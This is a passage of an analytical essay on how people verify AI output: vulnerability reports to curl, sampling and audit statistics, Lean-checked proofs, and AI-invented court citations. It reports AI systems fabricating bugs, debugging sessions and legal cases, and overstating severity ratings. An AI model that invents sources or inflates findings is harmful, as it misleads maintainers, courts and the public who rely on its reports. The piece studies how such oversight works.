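Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of each finding it has reported or plans to report. Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 findings marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Garrity believes the project is overwhelming maintainers with "underwhelming findings". Infosecurity Magazine, which published the article, asked Anthropic for comment but had received none by publication.

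Anthropic's own figures are somewhat more favorable to the project. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) reports that maintainers had patched 629 of the findings, though only 217 are marked "fixed" in the ledger. It also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which doesn't make its count wrong. The choice of denominator matters even more. VulnCheck compared the 217 with all 37,966 candidates, including flaws that nobody had reported to maintainers, so its ratio doesn't show how slowly maintainers fix the flaws they know about. They had patched 12% of the 5,087 findings they had received.

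Anthropic wrote in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it had found over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities but had reviewed only about 6,000, and was still "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". The new service, OSS Scanner, lets maintainers request a scan and sort through the results themselves, which moves much of the checking from Anthropic to them.

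### Confirming a flaw and repairing it

None of these figures measures how long anybody spent reading. A report may be unpatched because the maintainer hasn't opened it, has read it and disagreed, or has agreed but not yet written the fix. At least 3,006 of the unpatched reports had received a reply, so the backlog doesn't consist mainly of unopened reports, though a reply doesn't mean the maintainer confirmed the problem.

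The curl project gives a better idea of how maintainers spend their time on security reports, because its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes about them in unusual detail. Curl is an open-source program for transferring data over the internet, with billions of installations. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, Stenberg (2025) described a team of seven experienced maintainers who received three or four reports a week, a small fraction of which turned out to describe real vulnerabilities. Several maintainers usually worked on each report, and they took between a few hours and several days to decide whether the vulnerability was real.

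In his October slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) reports that assessing each report still takes hours to days, while fixing a confirmed flaw is usually quick. At curl, people therefore do most of the work before they know whether there is anything to repair. Other projects may have harder repairs or fewer people to make them.

### From invented flaws to real ones

The curl project began paying rewards for valid security reports in 2019. By 2025 it was receiving a stream of AI-written reports about flaws that didn't exist. One report, examined in Stenberg's slides, described a function that isn't in the code, a debugging session that never took place and a crash that didn't happen. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) calls this an attempt to reduce "terror reporting".

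The invented reports faded away, but the volume grew. In May, Stenberg wrote in a post quoted by Willison (2026) that reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate, more than one a day, and that their quality was "way higher than ever before". He wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that by October the reports were typically accurate, though much too wordy, and he objected to people who told him to ignore them. It's hard to say how much the end of the rewards contributed, since the models were improving at the same time.

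Good reports took more work to check than bad ones. A maintainer can refute a report about a nonexistent function by searching the code for it. A correct report of odd behaviour takes much longer to judge, because someone has to work out whether an attacker could exploit it.

On 5 November, Anthropic's scanner sent curl 45 reports in a single email. It rated one of the flaws as medium severity and the other 44 as low. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

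| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

A maintainer who applied the last report's suggested patch without checking it would have introduced into curl the vulnerability the report warned about.

Only 11% of the curl reports described vulnerabilities, but that figure isn't directly comparable with the 94.2% that Anthropic's outside firms confirmed, because the firms count a finding as valid if the bug is real, even when the maintainers are unlikely to fix it. By that standard, 41 of the 45 curl reports, or 91%, were valid. The scanner was good at finding bugs but poor at identifying which ones mattered for security. Curl had also recently raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability.

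The scanner has still been useful to curl. In September, a researcher at Anthropic used it to find a flaw that could, under rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. The maintainers confirmed it within hours and rated it high severity, a rating they had given only two other published flaws since 2021. The security company AISLE, which also uses AI, has found 35 published vulnerabilities in curl. In *A curl audit by Aisle*, Stenberg (2026) credits both the tools and the skilled people behind those reports.

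### Eight unread reports a day

Suppose a maintainer receives 20 reports a day, needs 30 minutes to assess each one, and has six hours a day for the job. Assessing all 20 would take ten hours, so the maintainer gets through 12 and leaves eight. After 20 working days, 160 reports are unread. If the maintainer works through the oldest first, a report that arrives then will wait about 13 working days, however serious it is.

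To keep up, the maintainer needs to receive no more than 12 reports a day, find ten hours a day for checking, or spend only 18 minutes on each report. The last change is the easiest to make without deciding to, and it would probably lower the detection rate without anyone noticing at the time.

Just keeping up isn't comfortable either, because reports come in bunches and some take longer than others. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, with *a* arrivals a day and a capacity of *c*, the average number of reports waiting or under review is

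a / (c − a)

as long as *a* is smaller than *c*. With a capacity of 12, an average of 11 arrivals a day means 11 reports on the desk at a typical moment, but nine arrivals means only three. A modest cut in volume can therefore make a large difference to someone who is nearly keeping up.

Curl's real queue has been worse than this. The maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026 so that they could rest. In October, Stenberg (2026) wrote in a weekly letter that about ten reports a day had arrived over a weekend and the days after it, and that sorting them had taken most of the week. Even at two hours each, ten reports take 20 hours, which is more than three people can do in a six-hour day.

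### Choosing what to read

Maintainers can reduce the load by requiring a reproducible demonstration, such as a short script that triggers the flaw. The reporter then does some of the work, and the maintainer can run the script instead of reasoning through the code. Like a failing test, the script makes a silent defect visible. If the reported crash was invented, the maintainer finds out as soon as the script runs without causing it.

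A demonstration proves that something happens, but not that it is a vulnerability. Anthropic's 45 reports came with demonstrations, but most of the flaws weren't vulnerabilities. Stenberg complains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) about AI-generated reports that combine options in ways no real user is likely to. A strict rule requiring demonstrations would also turn away genuine flaws that are hard to trigger on demand.

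Reporters can do more of this checking before they send anything. KIberblick, which runs its own small AI search, does a second check and a demonstration before every report. It says projects have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. This figure is self-reported, and the findings may have been easier to fix than Anthropic's, but it fits curl's experience with AISLE.

Merging duplicates also saves some reading, since people who run the same tools on the same code find the same flaws. In Anthropic's ledger, 1,654 of 7,349 entries, or about 23%, were duplicates. If the maintainer who gets 20 reports a day could remove that share without spending any time on it, 15 or 16 would remain, which is still more than the 12 there is time for.

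VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) interprets the rise in duplicates, from two in September, as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. That seems to be a misreading, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. If someone else had already reported the flaw, the entry counts as withdrawn or stays in the ledger with a note. The duplicates are better evidence that the models' output needs sorting before anyone sends it out.

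Ranking reports by harm lets people read the most dangerous ones first. Since 26 October, curl has handled low- and medium-severity reports in public and kept only high and critical ones private. Over 90% of past submissions quickly turned out to be below high severity, so most of the work will now happen in public. Stenberg doesn't expect each report to take less work, but he hopes more people will share it. However, attackers can read about the less severe flaws before users have the fix.

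A useful ranking depends on accurate severity ratings. KIberblick mentions an analysis in which Anthropic's Claude rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. With 20 reports a day, Claude would rate about 18 as urgent, and the maintainer could still read only 12. Maintainers would rate about ten as urgent, few enough to read in a day, but somebody has to look at a report to rate it. The errors at least mostly overstate severity, which is safer than understating it. Stenberg says reporters almost never understate a problem.

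### What a clean sample proves

Some items will go unread however they are ranked. Checking a random sample of them gives an idea of how many errors they contain. An organisation can estimate errors the same way in the high-confidence cases it lets an AI decide alone.

If a share *p* of all items is wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen items contain no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that a clean sample leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

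p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 items this is 0.99%, so a checker who finds no errors in 300 can say that the error rate is probably below about 1%. A simple approximation is 3/*n*. The size of the whole collection hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than the sample.

This assumes that the checker recognises every error. With a detection rate of *d*, the limit becomes roughly 3/(*d* × *n*), so a checker who finds half the errors can rule out only error rates above about 2%, and one who finds 30% can rule out only rates above about 3.3%. People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so they are least reliable on the samples most likely to come back clean.

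Sampling takes a lot of time when each item needs careful study. Checking 300 reports at 30 minutes each would take our maintainer 25 working days. Sampling is better suited to extracted figures or short answers.

The items also have to be chosen at random. Anthropic's outside firms have reviewed 6,376 findings, far more than 300, but they gave priority to those rated high or critical. Their 94.2% confirmation rate is therefore weak evidence about the other 31,590.

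The detection rate also matters when a search finds nothing. On 24 August 2026, Stenberg wrote that tools from Anthropic and OpenAI could find nothing more in curl. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) reports that AISLE's system then found six vulnerabilities within days. Fort was advertising AISLE's product, but the high-severity flaw that Anthropic's own scanner found in September also shows that the earlier empty results reflected the tools' limits more than the state of curl's code.

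Random samples are particularly bad at finding rare, serious faults. If one item in 10,000 would cause a disaster, a random sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including it, and a checker who recognises half of such faults has a 1.5% chance of catching it. If the disaster would cost $10 million, the average loss is $1,000 per item. Ordinary errors that cost $1,000 each and affect 1% of items add an average of $10 per item. The sample gives a good estimate of the smaller loss but almost no information about the larger one.

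When security reports arrive faster than people can check them, the usual approach is to read every report in the most dangerous category and sample the rest. If curl's maintainers had instead read only a random tenth of all their September reports, they would have had a 90% chance of missing the report of the worst flaw in years. Sampling the less dangerous categories is still useful because a serious flaw that looks trivial will be placed there.

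### Planted threats

The formula requires a value for *d*, and the most direct way to measure it is to plant known errors among the real items. Airports have done this for years. With threat image projection, an X-ray machine adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener then learns that it was a test, whether or not they reported the object. This gives the airport a detection rate, and screeners see threats more often than they would in real bags alone.

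The clearest evidence that this can also keep people alert comes from laboratory experiments by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in 2007. They tried several ways to stop volunteers from missing rare targets in simulated baggage searches, and most failed. It did help to give volunteers short bursts of searching in which targets were common and they got feedback after every image. The volunteers then stayed more ready to report a target during the longer stretches that followed, when targets were rare and they got no feedback.

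This suggests that a concentrated burst of tests may do more than the occasional planted image. It doesn't show that projected images help airports catch more real weapons, which is very hard to measure because nobody knows how many get through.

Seeded errors also use up attention. If the maintainer who can read 12 reports a day receives one planted report daily, checking it takes a twelfth of the available time, and collecting 50 results takes 50 working days. If the maintainer recognises half of the 50, the margin of error on the detection rate is still about 14 percentage points either way. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones, as Panko suspected of spreadsheets, in which case the calculated limit on the error rate will be too low. A company could reasonably ask paid reviewers to do this extra checking, but volunteers who already receive too many reports would have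 good reason to resent it.

### Testing the people instead of the output

All these methods check the machine's output. In an October 2026 proposal, Bodkin and colleagues suggest examining the people responsible for that output. They worry that staff at companies that use AI to do AI research will approve work that none of them understands. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code.

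In a comprehension audit, independent experts choose a piece of finished work, such as a change to the way a company trains its models. After studying it, they question the people responsible at short notice, in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, much like a thesis examination. Staff may use AI tools to find and display their work but not to produce answers. Every important aspect of the design, code and process must have at least one staff member who can explain it adequately. Staff do not have to explain why a model behaves as it does internally, because nobody in the field knows.

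The result is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until staff have closed the gap. A unit responsible for repeated failures would lose its permission to release anything. A failure isn't supposed to affect anyone's performance review, which should make people more willing to admit what they don't know.

Auditors can't examine everything, so the proposal relies on sampling. A 99% chance of catching at least one failure takes 17 random audits if 25% of the work would fail, and 90 if 5% would. Bodkin and colleagues consider 17 audits a modest number for three months. They recommend that auditors also look for warning signs, since random selection is slow to uncover rarer failures.

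These numbers assume that auditors always recognise a lack of understanding. If they recognised it half the time, the number of audits needed would rise from 17 to 35, or from 90 to 182. A clean result also proves less than the 99% might suggest. By the same reasoning as for the 300 items, 17 passes in a row are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 16%, so there might be nobody at the company who properly understands as many as one in six pieces of work.

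The time an audit takes depends mostly on preparation. If two auditors each spend a working week preparing and then meet four members of staff for 90 minutes, one audit takes 89 hours. Seventeen audits would take about 1,500 hours, or a quarter's full-time work for three people, and 90 audits would take about 15 people the same period. (The staffing figures are assumptions for the example.) A large AI company can afford that, but the auditors must be as expert as the staff they examine, and such people are scarce. Delayed releases would probably cost far more than the auditors' time, and would give managers a strong reason to dispute the grades.

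Some of the benefit could come before any audit. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation. Staff who know they may be questioned next week have a reason to read what their agents wrote, but also to rehearse their answers, so the auditors give little notice and look for records from the time of the decision.

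A pass would not mean that the work is correct, since the analyst who repeated an AI's mistake about returned products could have explained every step of the calculation and still approved the wrong number. A failure is easier to interpret, because someone who can't explain what they approved could not have checked it properly.

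## Machine-checked proofs: what is left for people to read

A comprehension audit tests whether staff understand the work they approved. In mathematics, people can now find out that an argument is valid without understanding or even reading it, if its author writes it in a language a computer can check. They still have to read the statement it proves.

### How a proof checker works

A formal proof is a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom (a starting assumption) or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) describes the mathematician David Hilbert's version, which has only one such rule: if the list already contains A and "A implies B", the author may add B. Anyone can check a line by comparing it with earlier ones. This takes patience but no mathematical judgement, so a computer can do it.

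The most popular proof checker among mathematicians is Lean, according to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. Its logic is more elaborate than Hilbert's, but it works on the same principle. To prove that 2 + 2 = 4, for example, Lean builds the whole numbers from 0 and an operation "next", so that 2 is next(next(0)). Addition has two rules:

x + 0 = x

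x + next(y) = next(x + y)

Applying the second rule twice and the first rule once gives

2 + 2 = next(2 + 1) = next(next(2 + 0)) = next(next(2)) = 4.

In a long proof, a person or an AI writes larger steps than these, Lean expands them into basic ones, and a small program called the kernel checks each basic step. The reader has to trust the kernel but not the proof's author. If an AI writes a million lines of invalid proof, the kernel will reject the first step that doesn't follow. A proof can also cover every case at once, whereas an ordinary software test covers only the examples someone thought to try.

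An author can cheat by adding an axiom that assumes the result, or by writing "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Both are easy to search for. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes an AI-written proof of a result in quantum computing theory. It reports that an automatic search found no unfinished steps and only the three standard axioms of classical mathematics.

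The kernel can have bugs. Lean has had at least one soundness bug, which could have let the kernel accept an invalid proof. But many experts can inspect one small program that everybody uses, and they can run important proofs through it again. *ProofVMM* (2026), a paper on auditing Lean proofs, cites an independent rerun of the recent proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had 175,187 files of code.

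Formal proofs used to take too much work for most purposes. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human labour. In September 2026, Anthropic's AI agents wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. When the mathematician who writes the blog Xena tried to check its 13 million lines, his own computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

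### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is 3 or more. Here is an attempt to state it in Lean:

```
def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

In words, for all natural numbers x, y, z and n, if n is at least 3, then xⁿ + yⁿ does not equal zⁿ. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) uses the same example to show how easily a statement goes wrong. The statement is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the definition because it checks only that the statement is well formed, not that it is true.

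Nobody could prove this version, so anyone who tried would discover the mistake. But someone could easily disprove it, and Lean would correctly confirm that `FermatsLastTheorem` is false. A reader who saw only the name and the result might think a computer had disproved a famous theorem. Adding the conditions x > 0, y > 0 and z > 0 fixes the statement.

A mistake that makes the statement too weak is harder to notice. Suppose the author added those conditions but typed n = 4 instead of n ≥ 3. Fermat proved that case, and Lean would accept his short, valid argument as a proof of `FermatsLastTheorem`. Only someone who knew the theorem and compared it with the code would notice that the code left out nearly all of it.

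Something similar happens in practice, though not always by mistake. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Xena reports that in about 38 of the 290, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is Corollary 5.4, a lesser result from the same paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who assumed that Lean code meant a computer had checked the main theorem would be wrong about 13% of the time.

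The written proof can also differ from the formal one. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found this in OpenAI's work on the equations that describe how fluids flow. If the formal statement is right, the theorem still holds despite such a mismatch, because the formal proof does not depend on the written one. But Lean has not checked the article that mathematicians will read. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can resolve every possible ambiguity in written mathematics, though this does not prevent a specialist from checking a particular statement.

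### 15,000 pages and 5,600 lines

The largest test of this method so far concerns groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. A cube has 24 rotations that leave it looking the same. Doing any two in a row has the same effect as one of the 24, and each can be undone by another rotation in the set, so the 24 rotations form a group. Finite simple groups are the basic parts from which all finite groups are built. The classification theorem lists them all, with 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups.

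The original proof is roughly 15,000 pages long, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians, though Scientific American notes that some people put it closer to 10,000 pages. On 26 October 2026, the company Axiom Math released a version that Lean had checked in full. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom, 2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

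The work exposed many errors in the published articles. Most were minor, such as misprints, wrong table entries and missing hypotheses (conditions a result needs to be true). Axiom counted 34 noteworthy problems, or about one every 440 pages. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key part of the classification. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains that the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Axiom's team proved it by another route. Mathematicians had therefore reached the right conclusion, despite faults that had been in print for decades.

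When an author leaves out a hypothesis, readers who know the subject may supply it in their heads, as the doctors did with wrongly expanded abbreviations. The kernel can't do this, so any step that needs the missing hypothesis fails.

The kernel offers no such protection for the theorem's final statement. That statement can look short. In *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*, van Doorn (2019) wrote by hand a statement that any finite simple group must be of one of the listed types. But each type needs a definition, and some definitions are long. According to Xena, the file with Axiom's statement uses more than 250,000 lines of other code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that give the theorem its meaning.

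This still leaves people far less to read. At a minute per line, one person would need about 93 hours for 5,600 lines and about 360 working years for 43.1 million. But on 12 November, more than two weeks after the release, Xena's author had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He considered the fact that Axiom's code proves the statement by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

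That evidence is stronger than it sounds, but it covers only some mistakes. If the code for one sporadic group described the wrong group, the real one would probably be missing from the list, which would make the theorem false and impossible to prove. But if a definition let in groups that don't belong, every real simple group would still be on the list, so a statement like van Doorn's would remain true and the proof would go through. A definition of "simple" that was too narrow would also make the theorem easier to prove.

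Specialists could use Lean to help check the definitions. In *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, Höhn (2026) separately built 15 of the 26 sporadic groups and proved how many elements each has, which specialists can compare with published tables. If someone proved that Axiom's definitions produce the same groups, people would have much less to read. They would still have to read the definitions of the other 11, including the largest, the Monster, which has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

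Links to the source help too. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes a later project that links every piece of Lean code to the matching entry in a 7,500-page reference work, so a reader can compare the two. For the quantum computing proof, one of the original paper's authors helped the team check the main theorem and every definition it relies on, looking for weakened conclusions and extra conditions.

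### What the Yang–Mills committee had to judge

Quantum Yang–Mills theory is part of the physics of the strong nuclear force. In October 2026, OpenAI had an AI-written proof that the theory exists as a well-defined mathematical object. It gave the material to a committee of five physicists, led by David Gross, who hadn't asked for it. Lausson (2026) reported in *1 147 pages d'une complexité « redoutable »* that the written version was 1,147 pages long and that the committee refused to publish it before checking it.

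Douglas, Gross and colleagues wrote in their 3 November statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements in the formal proof matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the formal proof agreed with the written one. Lean had already checked the steps of the formal proof.

In their statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues reported that the formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The problem resembles the version of Fermat's theorem with n = 4, but it took people who knew what physicists require of the theory to notice it. The committee wrote its own stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them. Because the experts had specified what to check, they could again rely on the computer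 to check it.

The committee also concluded that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction relies on. A proof checker can't detect this, because a borrowed step is as valid as an original one, so someone who knows the literature has to check for it.

Other scientists objected to the delay caused by checking before release, and the committee conceded that a group like theirs should not set such a policy for itself. It released the rest of OpenAI's material on 25 November, marked as unassessed. Five experts can examine only so many definitions, even when a computer checks the steps, and the committee warned that it could not promise to review every proof that people sent in.

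DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue in *The Industrialization of Noise* that this shortage of attention defeats the whole approach. They and Alan Perlis argued in 1979 that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and reusing it. They call OpenAI's release of 722 papers "industrial pollution", because nobody has time to find the valuable ones.

Their objection is strong if the purpose of a proof is understanding, but weaker if people only want to know whether a theorem is true, since the social process they defend missed 34 noteworthy problems in the classification that a machine later found. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, takes a middle position in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results that Lean has verified, but considers this an appeal to authority, and says he won't know that OpenAI's results are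 true until he has studied them himself.

### Where else this could work

A machine-checked proof lets people accept a result without following the work behind it, but someone must first write down exactly what would make the result correct. People can do this for arithmetic and for many programs. A program that sorts a list, for example, must return the items in order and return the same items it received. Without the second requirement, a program that always returned an empty list would count as correct.

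The certificate saves reading only if the requirements are easier to check than the work itself. This is true of a sorting program, which may use a complicated method to achieve a simple result. For the billing function that ignored refunds, the requirements would be nearly as long as the code. A proof would still have exposed the omission if the person who wrote the requirements had remembered refunds.

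Database queries can also have certificates. A proof could establish that a query counts every unit bought in November that a customer later returned, with no order missed or counted twice. The AI's wrong answer in the returned-items task would have passed this check, because it was a correct count of units. No proof can settle whether the company needs a count of units or of distinct products.

A machine-checked proof cannot certify a forecast either. It can establish that a prediction of next year's sales follows from a model and its assumptions, but not that customers will behave as the model assumes. The marketing analysis that left out holidays, for example, could have included a correct proof of every calculation.

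## Duties to check: court filings, a paid report and the EU AI Act

When no computer can certify a result, organisations often give a named person the duty to check the output and answer for any errors.

Court filings are a good test of this approach because the check is quick. Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions, and language models sometimes invent these decisions. Anyone with access to a legal database can check in a minute or two whether a cited case exists. US federal courts also imposed a duty to check before chatbots arrived. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, lawyers who present most kinds of filing certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its legal claims, and judges can punish those who haven't.

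### Three names on a motion

*Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, describes how five invented citations got past an experienced team. In May 2025, William Cranford of the large law firm Butler Snow drafted two routine motions in defence of a former head of Alabama's prisons. His supervisor, Matthew Reeves, asked ChatGPT for supporting cases and added its answers without looking any of them up. Cranford corrected the grammar, signed the motions and filed them. He said he didn't normally check citations that his supervisors had added. William Lunsford, who led the group, never read the first motion. He scanned the second on a Sunday night and approved it within about 15 minutes.

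All three names appeared on both motions, but nobody had checked the new citations. The opposing side exposed them eight days after the first filing. Four of the five were in one paragraph, and looking up any of those four would have revealed the problem.

The firm had warned its lawyers in 2023 that AI research could look perfect and be entirely wrong. Its policy required written permission and full checks, and Reeves admitted he knew about the limits on AI use. Lunsford said he had never known Reeves, in more than ten years, to add a citation without validating it. The court was unimpressed because Lunsford had described no procedure that would have alerted him to an unvalidated citation.

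However, his trust was nearly always justified. Butler Snow paid another law firm to examine the team's filings since April 2023 in Alabama's federal courts and the federal appeals court above them. Twenty-eight lawyers went through more than 2,400 citations and found no other invented ones. Five in about 2,400 is 0.2%. Checking feels pointless when errors are that rare, because a colleague who checked 100 of the citations at random would have had only about a 19% chance of finding an invented one.

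The court publicly reprimanded the three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. It also ordered them to send its decision to their clients, opponents and judges in every pending case. It released the firm without punishment because the firm had taken reasonable precautions.

### Have sanctions changed behaviour?

The court chose these penalties because it thought the number of cases showed that fines and embarrassment had failed. Rodriguez (2026), in *Harboring No Hallucinations*, draws the same conclusion from the growing number of federal cases, in which individual lawyers' fines ranged from $250 to $7,500.

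Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is the best-known database of decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI. It also includes a few decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. Most entries involve false citations, but some involve false quotations or misdescribed cases. Charlotin leaves out mere allegations, and he cannot count inventions that nobody noticed.

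Charlotin's database held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. The running total can only rise, but the quarterly figures have fallen. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in nearly eight weeks of the fourth. At that pace the fourth quarter would end with about 200, though he may still find more decisions from recent months. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a slightly earlier running total, not the quarterly figures, as evidence that "the cases keep growing".

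Neither the earlier rise nor the recent fall tells us much about sanctions, because the count depends on several things at once:

recorded cases = (filings written with AI) × (share of drafts with invented material) × (share of those that nobody corrects before filing) × (share of those that a court notices and reports)

Sanctions should reduce the share of AI fabrications that lawyers fail to correct before filing. Suppose the number of filings written with AI triples and courts become twice as likely to notice fabrications. If nothing else changes, recorded cases will rise sixfold. If they rise only fourfold, the share of fabrications that lawyers let through must have fallen by a third, even though the count looks alarming.

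*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

Charlotin, who has built an automatic citation checker, mostly credits the recent fall to better models and tools. But *Commit or Abstain?* cites research showing that the rate of invented citations did not consistently fall over eight generations of ChatGPT models, and that GPT-5.1 invented them more often than the best version from mid-2024. Newer models and checking tools could still explain the decline, as could lawyers' fear of sanctions.

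Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves would help show whether sanctions or better models caused the decline in cases. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) counted 1,058 US cases in the database by June, about 60% of them from people without a lawyer. These people have no law licence to lose, and New York judges have avoided fining them heavily, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026). If sanctions caused the decline, lawyers' cases should have fallen faster than those of people representing themselves, whereas better models should have reduced both.

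Many people without a lawyer also have difficulty checking citations. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) notes that they lack access to commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI can invent cases. Free tools, such as those Hicks describes, may do more to help them check than a larger fine would.

### Penalties and procedures

Individual cases show that a penalty doesn't always deter even the person who received it. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 for a brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. Another federal judge had sanctioned the same lawyer in 2025 for reckless conduct, though Elrod does not say that the earlier case involved AI. National Law Review's *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks of Using Unchecked AI in Litigation* (2026) describes a New York lawyer who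 repeatedly filed false citations until the judge imposed sanctions that ended the case. These cases can't show how common relapses are, because a lawyer who checks every citation after one fine doesn't come before a judge for this again.

The rule for when a check is worth its cost suggests why small fines might fail. Suppose a lawyer needs an hour, worth $300, to look up every citation in a brief. AI has invented something in 2% of such briefs, a judge notices half of these, and the fine is $5,000. Skipping the check then costs an average of $50 in fines. If being caught also costs the lawyer $100,000 in lost work, the average rises to $1,050 and the check becomes worthwhile. (These figures are invented for the example.)

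This argument for harsher penalties doesn't fit the Butler Snow lawyers very well. They already had a great deal to lose and seem not to have weighed the risk at all. Cranford assumed that Reeves had looked up the cases, and a larger fine would not necessarily have corrected that assumption. The procedure the firm promised in response may do more. It would require someone to confirm that each citation exists, is accurate and is relevant before a document goes to court.

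In 2024, Elrod's federal appeals court considered making lawyers certify either that they had not used AI or that a person had checked its text, but decided that existing rules were enough. In February 2026, Elrod wrote that the problem was getting worse, although she still thought the rules could handle it. In May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court began requiring filings to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. If other states keep their old rules, researchers could compare them with Florida, which would provide much better evidence than a worldwide total.

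The errors are also becoming harder to find. Elrod writes that false quotations and statements attributed to real cases now often take the place of invented cases. A search for the case name won't expose these, so someone has to read the decision. The law firm Steptoe quotes another federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, which said that confirming a case exists is not enough and that a competent lawyer "must also read and reason".

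When lawyers don't check, the work passes to opponents and judges, who can miss the error too. The ABA Journal describes a lawyer who put invented cases into a proposed order that the trial court adopted. Her client appealed. The appeals court agreed that relying on the cases was an error, but held that he had lost the right to complain because his own lawyer hadn't verified them. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* adds that AI inventions have led judges into errors as well.

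Courts appear to reward honesty after an error is discovered. *After the Hallucination* (Feldman, 2026) reviewed 100 recent cases involving US lawyers and found that those who promptly admitted the problem faced serious consequences much less often. This gives lawyers a reason to correct the record quickly, which limits the damage, but little additional reason to check their filings beforehand.

### A consultant's report

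In court, the other side has a strong reason to look for mistakes, but a consultant's report may have no such reader. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review a system that automatically penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The report, which the department published in July 2025, cited academic works that didn't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment.

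That October, the Associated Press reported that Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, had found up to 20 errors in Deloitte's report. He was alerted when he saw that it credited a professor at his university with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used the language model GPT-4o, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said that the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed.

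Rudge recognised the false book because he knew the field, but someone without his knowledge could have caught it by searching a library catalogue. At five minutes each, 140 references would take less than 12 hours to check, a small part of a contract this size. Deloitte had its fee and reputation at stake, and the department also had reasons to read carefully, but these incentives evidently weren't enough to get every reference checked before publication.

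The unchanged recommendations are also only mildly reassuring. If a conclusion stays the same after the sources cited for it are removed, it may never have depended much on them.

### What the AI Act requires of overseers

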